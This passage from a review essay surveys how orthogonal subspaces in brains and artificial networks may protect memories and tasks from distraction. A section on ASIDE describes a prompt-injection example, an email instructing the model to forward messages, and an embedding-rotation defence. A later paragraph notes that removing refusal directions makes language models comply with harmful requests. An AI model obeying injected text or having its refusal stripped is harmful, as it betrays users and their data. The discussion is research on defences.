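A full report would also have to separate a wider angle from a weaker distractor signal. Suppose the true angle stays at 60 degrees during training and both axes start with a reliability of 0.9, so that the measured angle is 63 degrees. If the mouse learns to suppress the distractor and the reliability of the distractor axis falls to 0.4, the measured angle rises to 73 degrees, as if the code had rotated.

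### Better performance with more overlap

Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025), in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, found that mice performed better when two memory subspaces overlapped more. The mice heard two tones, separated by a one-second delay, and after another second had to lick if the tones matched. They had to remember a tone during the first delay and whether to lick during the second.

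The researchers recorded 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of six mice and 241 in the posterior parietal cortex of four. In prefrontal cortex, a decoder trained to distinguish high from low tones during the first delay could also distinguish "lick" from "don't lick" during the second. The angle between these two memory codes shrank over the delay, and smaller angles were associated with better performance. The researchers did not find this association in parietal cortex. When the mice heard the same tones without having to respond, the memory codes did not overlap in this way.

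The task had no distractor, and the mice did not need both memories at once, because they could forget the first tone after comparing the two. Reusing the same subspace would then cause little interference and might avoid the need to learn a second readout. This fits the trade-off between generalisation and confusion that Johnston and colleagues described for value codes. A wider angle should help only when two kinds of information are present together and the animal has to keep them apart.

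The mice did face that problem when the second tone arrived while they were still remembering the first. The neural population kept the two separate, representing tones as they were heard in one subspace and remembered tones in another. Partly different groups of neurons contributed to each subspace. In artificial networks that Osako and colleagues trained to reproduce the recordings, silencing one group mainly impaired the processing of tones, and silencing another mainly impaired memory. The separation therefore seems to depend partly on different cells handling hearing and memory.

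Noise could also have produced some of the association with performance. Mice with stronger memory signals might perform better and appear to have more overlap, because noise would widen their measured angles less. The angle between the codes for the first and second tones did not correlate with performance, so recordings from better mice probably weren't just cleaner overall. But the memory signals alone could still have differed in strength.

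### Silencing premotor cortex

Perturbation experiments began with motor planning, where researchers already knew a lot about the activity they wanted to disturb. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) used light to silence premotor cortex on one side of the brain while mice were preparing to lick. The activity that predicted the coming movement recovered quickly once the silencing ended. Silencing biased the mice's choices only if it came close to the response.

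After the researchers silenced one hemisphere, its activity recovered because the other hemisphere still held the information. It did not recover when they silenced both hemispheres or had cut the connection between them. This resistance to disturbance doesn't come from a null space, because silencing a hemisphere removes the plan from it along with everything else, so the disturbance is hardly orthogonal to the plan.

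The recovery is selective, however. *Relating circuit dynamics to computation*, a seminar abstract about this kind of experiment, reports that some dimensions of the activity are much more robust than others, and that the robust dimension carries nearly all the information about behaviour that a decoder can find. A memory could therefore survive a distractor either because the distractor never moved activity along the memory axis or because the circuit corrected the change. These two cases look the same at the end of the delay, so researchers have to look at activity during the disturbance and immediately after it to distinguish them.

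### Stimulating motor cortex during a reach

In a 2022 preprint, *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues compared two kinds of stimulation in monkeys performing a delayed-reach task. In two monkeys, they used light to excite neurons in M1 and PMd for 200 milliseconds at different points in the trial. This pushed the population's activity further than the largest distance between any two states in normal reaching, but did not change the path or speed of the reach. The only effect on behaviour was modestly slower reaction times when they stimulated PMd at the go signal.

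The push overlapped with the activity normally seen during a reach more than a random push would, though we might have expected the two to be orthogonal. But the push disappeared soon after the light went off, while normal reach activity changes slowly.

O’Shea and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the dimensions in which activity varies most from the dimensions that determine what the activity does next. These can differ because cortex contains both excitatory and inhibitory cells. Take one excitatory cell E and one inhibitory cell I, with

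dE/dt = −E + 5(E − I)

dI/dt = −I + 5(E − I)

and push E up by 1. The difference between the cells drives both of them up, so their summed activity rises from 1 to about 4 within one time constant. Meanwhile the difference itself fades, and after eight time constants both cells are almost back where they started. The disturbance was large, but it left nothing behind.

Normal reach activity also contains some of this joint rise in excitatory and inhibitory firing, so a push from the light shows up in the main dimensions of reach activity even if it misses the few dimensions that control how the reach develops. In a network of N neurons whose slow dynamics occupy K dimensions, a random push has about √(K/N) of its length within those dimensions. The researchers' model networks had one such dimension for every hundred neurons, so only about a tenth of a random push would reach them. The dimensions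 that control the reach differ from those in which activity is largest, as the selection vector does in decision networks.

In two other monkeys, electrical stimulation also shifted the whole population, but in some sessions it made the activity for different reach directions more alike. The researchers measured this with a contraction factor, the variance between conditions with stimulation divided by the variance without it. A value of 1 means no contraction, and 0 means that the activity is the same for all reaches.

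In M1, sessions with more contraction had larger changes in hand velocity. The contraction factor accounted for 63 percent of the differences between 12 sessions, while the size of the overall shift did not predict the change in velocity. This is the clearest result in favour of the prediction about pushes, and the researchers conclude that stimulation affects the reach only to the extent that it changes activity in the task subspace.

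But the experimenters did not choose the direction in which stimulation pushed the neural activity. Eleven of the 12 sessions used electrical current, and one used light. Current also excites nearby axons, including some that may lead directly towards the spinal cord, so a stronger effect of the current could have both deflected the hand and contracted the activity without either causing the other. In PMd, the relation was weaker and not significant.

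### Stimulating prefrontal cortex during a memory delay

Soldado-Magraner, Minai and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of working memory to prefrontal cortex microstimulation*, used the method in a way that came closer to distraction. Two monkeys remembered one of four locations, and during the delay the researchers stimulated their dorsolateral prefrontal cortex for 150 milliseconds. The researchers used 25 stimulation patterns, each through one or two electrodes.

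Immediately afterwards, about half of the recorded units had changed their firing. The differences in firing between remembered locations disappeared in some of these units and grew in others. Yet the monkeys looked at the correct location as often and as precisely as before, and their eye movements started only 3 milliseconds later.

The researchers compared two four-dimensional subspaces. One contained the main patterns of activity on trials without stimulation, and the other contained a stable code for the remembered location.

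| Conditions in which stimulation significantly changed activity | Right after stimulation | At the end of the analysed period |
|---|---|---|
| Main patterns of activity, monkey W | 74% | 15% |
| Main patterns of activity, monkey S | 100% | 19% |
| Memory subspace, monkey W | 25% | 1% |
| Memory subspace, monkey S | 12% | 0% |

The contrast is partly a result of the method. The researchers fitted the memory subspace to trials with and without stimulation, specifically to find dimensions that stimulation did not affect. The small changes there show that the method worked, not that the brain protects those dimensions in particular. The more informative finding is that such dimensions contained about 75 percent of the variance related to the remembered location. A classifier trained on trials without stimulation could also decode the location from this subspace on trials with stimulation, so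 a circuit with fixed weights could have kept using the memory.

The experiment didn't include a strong push along the memory axis, so we don't know whether one would have changed the monkeys' answers. The currents were also too weak to make the eyes move. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues cite earlier studies in which stimulation throughout the delay, or drugs that inactivated the area, did affect memory. Brief disturbances may do little harm because the circuit has time to recover.

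Other studies have disrupted memory with stimulation, but without measuring the relevant axes:

- *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review, describes monkeys that compared the directions of two moving stimuli. Stimulating cells in area MT that preferred the direction opposite to the remembered one disrupted performance during the delay.
- In *Neural correlates of memory updating in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2025), monkeys saw a series of cues on the left or right and had to look at either the latest or the one before. In an example session, stimulation increased errors when they needed the earlier cue and it had appeared on the side opposite the stimulated hemisphere. It had no effect when the earlier cue had appeared on the same side, or when they needed only the latest one.
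- Daume, Yebra and colleagues, in *Hippocampal stimulation reveals causal role of persistent neural activity*, stimulated the hippocampus of 30 patients for two seconds while they remembered images. The patients became slower and less accurate, and trials with greater disruption of the neural signal had worse performance.

The MT result is what we would expect from a push along the remembered feature, and the result on memory updating shows that the harm can depend on what the animal is remembering. But we can't tell from either result whether an equally large push along a distractor's code would have been harmless.

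### Stimulation along a measured distractor axis

To answer that, an experimenter would have to measure the memory and distractor codes in the same neurons and then push the activity along each of them during the delay. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment by December 2026. Its results could separate explanations that recordings alone cannot:

| How the memory survives a distractor | Push along the distractor axis | Push along the memory axis |
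|---|---|---|
| The distractor's direction doesn't affect the stored memory | No change in the animal's answers | Answers shift in the direction of the push |
| The codes overlap, but a gate keeps the distractor out | Answers shift, because the push bypasses the gate | Answers shift in the direction of the push |
| The circuit corrects disturbances | Little or no lasting change | Answers shift only if the animal responds soon afterwards |
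| Another area stores the memory | No change | No change |

If the codes partly overlap, the size of the effect should also depend on the angle between them. For example, if the readout lies along the memory axis and the codes are 60 degrees apart, a push along the distractor axis should shift the answers half as much as an equal push along the memory axis. The experimenter would have to vary the time between the push and the response, because recurrent connections can carry activity from an orthogonal direction into the memory after a delay.

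The main difficulty is pushing activity in the intended direction. An electrode excites whatever cells and axons are near it. Light can target chosen neurons, but those neurons immediately affect others. Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics*, notes that stimulating neurons chosen for their response to the task often has weak or counter-intuitive effects, and proposes using trained networks to choose better targets. Even then, the experimenter would have to record during or immediately after stimulation to check where the activity went. Stimulation could also create a pattern that the brain never produces by itself, and a lack of effect would then reveal little about real distractors.

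## Orthogonal subspaces in artificial networks

Researchers can test whether orthogonality protects a task from distraction much more easily in an artificial network than in a brain, because they can add any vector to the network's activity, remove any direction and rerun exactly the same trial. Engineers also sometimes build orthogonality into a network. Their results show whether the geometry can protect information, but to learn whether networks develop it without being designed to, researchers have to look for orthogonality that appears during ordinary training.

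### Weight changes in a null space

A network that learns a new task often gets worse at earlier ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Here the disturbance comes from a change in the weights and not from a distracting stimulus, but the algebra is the same. Suppose a layer turns an input x into an output Wx, and learning changes the weights by ΔW. The output for an old input becomes

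(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔW·x

so it stays the same if ΔW·x = 0. To guarantee this for all old inputs, let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span them, and let

P = I − UUᵀ

Multiplying a vector by P removes whatever part of it lies in the old inputs' subspace, so Px = 0 for every old input. If ordinary training asks for a change G, the network instead makes the change ΔW = κGP, where κ is the learning rate. Then

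ΔW·x = κGPx = 0

*Continual Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this rule as orthogonal weight modification, with P on the left because its weight matrix is transposed relative to the one here. On several benchmarks, the method matched or outperformed other methods for learning tasks one after another.

Suppose a unit has weights (2, 1), so it responds to an old input (1, 1) with 3. Training on a new task would change the weights by (4, 0). The projection removes the part of this change along (1, 1), which is (2, 2), and leaves (2, −2). The new weights are (4, −1), and the old input still gives 4 − 1 = 3. The response to a new input (1, 0) rises from 2 to 4, but without the projection it would have risen to 6.

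Protection slows new learning when the new inputs resemble the old ones. If a new input is at an angle θ to the old inputs' subspace, a training step changes the output by sin²θ times as much as it would without the projection. At 30 degrees that is a quarter, and at 0 degrees the network can't learn anything new about the input. The old inputs also use up dimensions, and once they span the whole input space, the projection removes every weight change and the layer can't learn.

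The guarantee also holds for deep networks, even those with nonlinear units. If the first layer's output for an old input doesn't change, the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on through the network. But the rule has to apply at every layer, and the guarantee holds only for the old inputs and their weighted sums.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) uses the same projection to change facts in a language model, such as the name of a country's president. Methods of this kind treat the input to a layer as a key and the output as the value stored under it. An edit should change the value for one key and leave the others unchanged. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) cites earlier work in which many edits led to gradual and then catastrophic forgetting. *AlphaEdit* projects each edit onto the null space of the keys to be preserved. It reports that adding this projection improved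 most of the existing editing methods tested, by more than a third on average.

A language model has far more facts to preserve than a layer has dimensions, so the exact null space is usually empty. An editing method has to treat directions in which the preserved keys vary very little as null, so each edit has some effect on other facts. Complete isolation wouldn't always be desirable either. If a country gets a new president, the model should also change its answer about who lives in the presidential palace.

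### Similar items and overlapping keys

Facts about similar things tend to have similar keys. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *Attention Is Not Retention*, analysed what happens when a memory stores each value vᵢ under a key kᵢ by adding all the pairs into one matrix. If the keys have length one, looking up key j returns

vⱼ + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other items. The unwanted part is zero only if the keys are orthogonal. In their experiments, retrieval collapsed with as few as five facts when the average cosine between keys was above 0.6, and with about 20 to 75 facts at moderate similarity.

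High-dimensional spaces can hold many nearly orthogonal keys. Zahn and colleagues quote an estimate that 7,000 dimensions can hold about 40 million vectors whose cosines stay below 0.1. But training a language model places related concepts close together, which helps it generalise, so the keys don't spread out across the available space. Johnston and colleagues described the same trade-off for value codes in monkeys.

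Zahn and colleagues conclude that a reliable memory needs orthogonal keys and that no increase in model size can overcome the problem. That is too strong, because the interference also depends on how the memory stores the pairs. Suppose two keys have a cosine of 0.6. Simple addition returns v₁ + 0.6v₂ for the first key. If the memory instead stores v₁ under

q₁ = (k₁ − 0.6k₂) / 0.64

then q₁·k₁ = 1 and q₁·k₂ = 0, and treating v₂ in the same way makes retrieval exact for both keys. This is the readout perpendicular to the distractor from the two-neuron example, and it works for any set of linearly independent keys. It amplifies noise in the lookup key, here by 1.25, and the memory has to take existing keys into account whenever it adds a new one. Their experiments are therefore good evidence against storing similar items by simple addition, but not evidence that every memory needs right angles.

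### Rotating data away from instructions

Text in a document can distract a language model if it looks like an instruction. If someone asks a model to summarise an email containing an instruction to forward all messages to a stranger, the model should summarise that instruction without obeying it.

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first represents each one as a vector called an embedding. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaves those of instruction tokens unchanged. One such rotation groups the coordinates in pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The dot product of the original and rotated pairs is −ab + ab = 0, so every token's embedding as data is orthogonal to its embedding as an instruction.

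To find the best angle, the researchers trained versions of the language model Qwen3-8B with eight rotations from 22.5 to 180 degrees. The score for separating instructions from data rose to 71.4 percent at 90 degrees and fell at larger angles. This is unusually direct evidence that the angle matters, because the researchers set it themselves. But each version was trained with its rotation, so the score reflects both the rotation and what the model learned to do with it.

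The score of 71.4 percent also shows that exact right angles at the input do not guarantee complete separation. One reason could be that later layers mix the two kinds of token again. Another is that the rotation makes each word's data embedding orthogonal to its own instruction embedding, but doesn't put instructions and data in orthogonal subspaces. Suppose a two-dimensional model represents the instruction "stop" by (1, 0) and the instruction "go" by (0, 1). As data, "stop" becomes (0, 1), the same code as the instruction "go". Such an exact match is unlikely in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the rotated embeddings can still occupy the same space as the original ones.

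*ASIDE* also relies on the service that runs the model to label each piece of text, for example by marking emails as data that the model should not obey. The monkeys in the distractor tasks had no such labels, so they had to tell target from distractor by timing, location or colour.

### Familiar and new tasks in small transformers

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can form near-orthogonal subspaces that nobody built in. A transformer can infer its task from examples in its prompt, either by recognising a task from training or by learning the pattern of a new one. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch so that they knew exactly which tasks the networks had seen.

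In the simplest experiment, each sequence was a series of rolls of a loaded six-sided die, and the network had to predict the next roll. Three dice produced 90 percent of the training sequences, and a varying number of rarer dice, up to 1,024, produced the rest. Other networks learned either chains in which each symbol affects the next or linear regression problems. The researchers averaged the hidden activity for each of the three common tasks and used the differences between these averages to define a task subspace.

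When there were few rare tasks, a network responded to new sequences by blending the tasks it had already learned. When there were many, it learned to estimate the new die directly from the rolls, and its activity for new tasks became nearly orthogonal to the subspace for the common ones. This transition apparently occurred because each rare task had too few examples for the network to memorise it. It disappeared when the researchers kept the amount of data per rare task constant.

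They then suppressed one subspace at a time. The table shows how much of a network's usual improvement from the context each suppression removed. A value above 100 percent means the network did worse than it would have with no help from the context.

| Training data | Task subspace suppressed: common tasks | Task subspace suppressed: new tasks | Second subspace suppressed: common tasks | Second subspace suppressed: new tasks |
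|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Chains of symbols | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing the same number of random directions reduced performance on new tasks by only 2 to 3 percent. This pattern is a double dissociation, in which damage to one component impairs one function and damage to another component impairs a different function. It is much stronger evidence of separate roles than an angle between subspaces, and stronger than anything from the brain recordings. The size of the effects is harder to interpret because the intervention subtracted 1.5 to 2.5 times the component, turning a signal of 1 into one between −0.5 and −1.5. Some of the damage could come from this reversed signal. The separation is also clear only in the middle layers. In the last layers, both kinds of task contribute to the same prediction, and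 the interventions affect both.

The search for the second subspace excluded any direction in the task subspace, so the two were orthogonal by construction. Yan and colleagues therefore repeated the search without this constraint for the networks trained on chains. They measured overlap as the average squared cosine of the principal angles, which is about 0.016 for random directions in these networks. Early in training, the directions that mattered for new tasks had an overlap of 0.08 to 0.14 with the task subspace. This overlap later fell to between 0.014 and 0.026, within the range expected by chance.

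The final angle is thus no wider than we would expect for two unrelated codes, but the codes were related at first and became unrelated as the network learned to handle new tasks. Yan and colleagues tentatively explain this change by suggesting that later layers treat activity in the task subspace as beliefs about which familiar task is in progress. Activity from a new task would corrupt those beliefs, so training would push it out of the subspace. This is the third of the three claims about orthogonal codes, that they arise because they offer protection. The timing supports it, but nobody has yet kept the two codes overlapping during training to see whether performance on familiar tasks gets worse. The researchers also prove that a network can't fit many new tasks into a small task subspace, but the proof doesn't require the new activity to be orthogonal to that subspace.

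A decoder would have been misleading about which directions these networks needed for their predictions. In the second and third layers after the first, the statistics of a new sequence were easiest to decode from directions that lay 84 to 99 percent inside the task subspace, but the directions the networks needed were orthogonal to that subspace. Langdon and Engel found a similar difference between what can be decoded from recurrent networks and what those networks use.

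Larger, pretrained language models show part of the same pattern. Yan and colleagues gave 12 models familiar tasks, such as translating English words into French, and unusual variants, such as writing the answer backwards. At the best layer, the task subspace explained 51 to 70 percent of the variation for familiar tasks, but 12 percent or less for the variants in 11 of the models. In Gemma-3-4B, it explained 41 percent for the variants, but nearly as much for ordinary prose that contained no task. That model also had the highest typical accuracy of the 12, so the lack of clear separation apparently did not hurt its performance. The researchers did not suppress any subspaces in these models.

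The two kinds of task also don't compete as a target and a distractor do, because each prompt contains only one. A smaller experiment comes closer to distraction. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 32 statements, some typical of a psychopath and some of a person interested in science, and asked it for another. The model's internal position between the two personas closely followed the proportion of each type of statement, with a correlation of 0.985. The researchers didn't tell the model which statements to ignore, so this wasn't a failure to resist distraction. It does show that two sources of the same kind of information share a subspace, where their effects blend.

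### Separate functions without right angles

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) asked in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* whether functions have to be orthogonal to be separable. They looked for three kinds of separation. In the strictest, each function has its own units. In a looser kind, each has its own set of orthogonal directions, and in the loosest, the directions need not be orthogonal.

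In the earlier two-neuron example, the loosest kind is enough to remove a distractor without damaging the memory. The memory raises A and B equally, and the distractor raises only A. If the memory has strength 3 and the distractor strength 2, the activity is (5, 3). Only the memory affects B, so its strength is B and the distractor's is A − B. Subtracting A − B from A leaves (3, 3), the memory alone, even though the two codes are 45 degrees apart. Removing everything along the distractor's axis would leave (0, 3), because it also removes the memory's contribution to A.

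To test this kind of separation, the researchers removed one component at every time step and measured how accuracy fell on two tasks. They summarised the result in an index:

index = smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop

Suppose removing the first component lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on its own task and 10 on the other, while removing the second lowers it by 50 on its own task and 5 on the other. The index is then 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Negative values count as zero.

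The first experiments used recurrent networks with 256 units that had learned 11 tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to choose the stronger of two stimuli. Networks with softplus units, whose outputs are always positive, showed a clear dissociation between these tasks at all three levels. In networks with tanh units, whose outputs can also be negative, the index was 0 for separate units, 0.37 for orthogonal directions and 0.47 for directions at any angle.

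The result most relevant to distraction comes from networks trained on the moving-dot task of Mante and colleagues. In these networks, neither separate units nor orthogonal directions produced a dissociation, whatever the number of dimensions. Non-orthogonal directions did, with a dissociation index of 0.28 for 15-dimensional components. Removing the motion component lowered accuracy on motion by about 39 percent and on colour by less than 4 percent, and removing the colour component produced the reverse pattern.

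In the same networks, regression axes for motion and colour were almost exactly orthogonal, with an average cosine of −0.03. They also predicted the strength of each feature well, explaining about 77 percent of its variance. But the networks barely depended on them, since removing either axis changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. An experimenter who had only recordings might have concluded that the orthogonal codes kept the features apart. The networks may still have used these axes, because an axis can be dispensable when other directions carry the same information. But the result does show that orthogonal regression axes can reveal very little about how a network separates two features.

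A flexible method might create a separation that the network doesn't have. Saha and colleagues checked for this with random transformations that stretched the space by the same amounts, and with components fitted to shuffled labels. Both controls gave an index of 0.01 or less. Tasks that share a computation also stayed inseparable, with an index of at most 0.05. The failure to find an orthogonal solution is weaker evidence, because the search could have missed one.

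The study also covers pretrained image and language models. The researchers checked whether images with the same content, or sentences with the same grammar, were close together in the matching component, but they did not measure behaviour after removing a component. For the image model Swin-Base, the style component picked out images in the same style 16 times as often as the content component did. The ratio was 7 with orthogonal directions and 1.1 with separate units. Language models also separated grammar from meaning much better with combinations of units than with separate units. These results show that the information can be separated, but not that the models process it separately.

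### Codes that change shape

All these methods describe a code by fixed, flat subspaces. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, studied recurrent networks whose codes curve and change shape over time. For each input u, they calculated how far the activity x moves when the input changes slightly:

G = ‖∂x/∂u‖²

If a small change in an input moves the activity a tenth as far as before, G falls to a hundredth of its earlier value.

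In a network that had to judge one of two inputs, depending on the context, G was at first about the same for both. By the time of the decision, G had fallen sharply for the irrelevant input, and the space had stretched near the decision boundary for the relevant one. The network thus kept the distractor from affecting its answer by compressing it, as the richly trained networks of Flesch and colleagues did. The angle between the two coding axes would not reveal this compression, because it doesn't change when one of the codes shrinks.

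Another network had to remember two directions and then report them in order. Its activity for all possible pairs formed a curved torus, so the code for one direction depended partly on the other. If the network had stored the directions in two orthogonal planes, with neither affecting the other's code, the torus would have been flat, meaning that it had no intrinsic curvature. The torus kept its shape during the delay. At recall, the network compressed the code for the direction to be reported later and turned the code for the current one towards the output.

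This may explain how items move from storage into use, which a fixed right angle couldn't explain in the sequence experiments in monkeys. But the evidence comes from networks trained on two simple tasks, and Pellegrino and Chadwick point out that different networks can produce the same geometry. They also studied each network with one fixed pattern of noise at a time, so they did not measure how well the curved code protects a memory from varying noise.

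### Orthogonal directions that interact

When a language model declines a harmful request, some of its activity lies along directions that control refusal. Removing such a direction can make the model comply. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal depends on more than one direction. In versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, the researchers found cones of up to five dimensions, where a cone contains every combination of its basis directions with weights of zero or more. Directions sampled from inside these cones also controlled refusal.

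The paper's finding is that several orthogonal directions can control the same behaviour. Their orthogonality isn't itself a finding, because the search algorithm forced the basis directions to be orthogonal. The paper also concludes that orthogonality alone doesn't make two directions independent under intervention, because a change along one can alter the effect of the other in later layers.

A single nonlinear unit can make signals along orthogonal directions interact. Suppose a unit adds the signals along two such directions and responds only to the part of the sum above 1. A signal of 1 along the first direction gives no response by itself, but it gives a response of 1 if there is also a signal of 1 along the second. The signals interact because the next layer reads both directions, even though the directions remain orthogonal.

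Normalisation lets a distractor weaken the task signal even when the readout completely ignores the distractor's direction. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activity to a standard size. If the task signal is 3 and nothing else is active, dividing the activity (3, 0) by its length gives a task signal of 1. An orthogonal distractor of 4 makes the activity (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so the task signal falls to 0.6. Tang and colleagues needed a similar normalisation to explain the weakened memory signal in monkey prefrontal cortex.

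### More features than dimensions

A space of n dimensions can have only n mutually orthogonal directions, but networks appear to represent many more features than they have dimensions. Researchers call this superposition. It works as long as only a few features are active at once, because the small overlaps between their directions then add up to little interference.

Pence, Yamada and Singh (2026), in *Recursive Binding on a Budget*, use a result known as the Welch bound to show how much overlap is unavoidable. If N directions share D dimensions and N is larger than D, the average squared cosine between them is at least

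(N − D) / (D(N − 1))

For three directions in a plane, the bound is 0.25, or a cosine of magnitude 0.5. Three lines 60 degrees apart achieve it. For 1,000 features in 128 dimensions, the bound is 0.0068, or a typical cosine of 0.083. Random directions have a typical cosine of 0.088, so even the best possible arrangement is hardly better than chance. Near-orthogonality between arbitrary features in a large network therefore needs no special explanation.

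Small overlaps can still add up. If 100 irrelevant features are active at the same strength as the relevant one, and their overlaps of 0.083 have random signs, the total interference is typically 0.083 × √100, or 0.83 of the relevant signal. A long stretch of irrelevant material might therefore harm such a network's performance even though a single distractor would not.

Engineers can reduce this interference by using a larger space. Pence and colleagues represent each stored item by several vectors and combine them into a tensor, an array with one axis per vector. The overlap between two items is then the product of the overlaps between their vectors, so two overlaps of 0.3 give a total overlap of 0.09. With 1,000 items and vectors of 128 dimensions, the typical interference is 2.8 times the signal with one vector per item, but about a quarter of the signal with two. The second vector also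 increases the size of the memory from 128 numbers to 16,384. The memory can't reconstruct an item directly, so it has to compare each possible item with the stored tensor.

### Distracting text and attention

A transformer has another way to deal with distractors that a population of neurons lacks. It keeps a separate vector for each token, so an irrelevant sentence does not immediately enter the same activity as the question. The content of other tokens arrives through attention, which adds them up with different weights. Each token has a key, the current position has a query, and the weight of token j is

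e^(q·kⱼ) / Σ e^(q·kᵢ)

An attention weight near zero keeps a distractor out regardless of the angle between the distractor and the task code, so attention acts more like a gate than a null space.

Orthogonality works differently here, because a token whose key is orthogonal to the query still gets some weight. Its score is 0, and e⁰ is 1. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 5 and 1,000 irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0. The relevant token gets e⁵ = 148 out of a total of 1,148, or 13 percent of the weight. To get 96 percent, it would need a score of 10. Even if the irrelevant tokens add only activity orthogonal to the task code, they dilute the relevant signal by taking up weight. To resist a long irrelevant passage, a network needs a large difference in scores as well as separate codes.

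These differences limit what we can learn about the brain from a transformer. In visual cortex, a new image activates many of the same neurons that responded to the previous one, and there is no separate copy for each moment. Recurrent networks are more like the brain in this respect, because each new input changes the activity that holds the memory. Even so, the tuning changes in the recurrent networks of Zahorodnii and colleagues differed from those in monkey neurons, so the brain may not use a mechanism that works in a network.

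Apart from *ASIDE*, none of the language-model studies here tested whether separate subspaces protect an answer from distracting text. Researchers could test this directly by giving a model the same question with and without an irrelevant passage and measuring how the passage shifts the model's activity at the position where the answer begins. They could then add that shift to the activity for the prompt without the passage, and compare its effect with that of equally large shifts along the task code and along random directions. If the part of the shift orthogonal to the task code changed the answer, orthogonality would not be enough to protect it. Removing only the part that overlaps with the task code would show how much of the distraction comes from that overlap.

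Such interventions can create unnatural activity, as stimulation can in a brain. Experimenters would therefore have to use shifts in activity from many real passages, as well as isolated vectors, and follow their effects through all later layers. They could go further by training several models with different amounts of overlap between the two codes, to test whether the angle itself makes a model less distractible.
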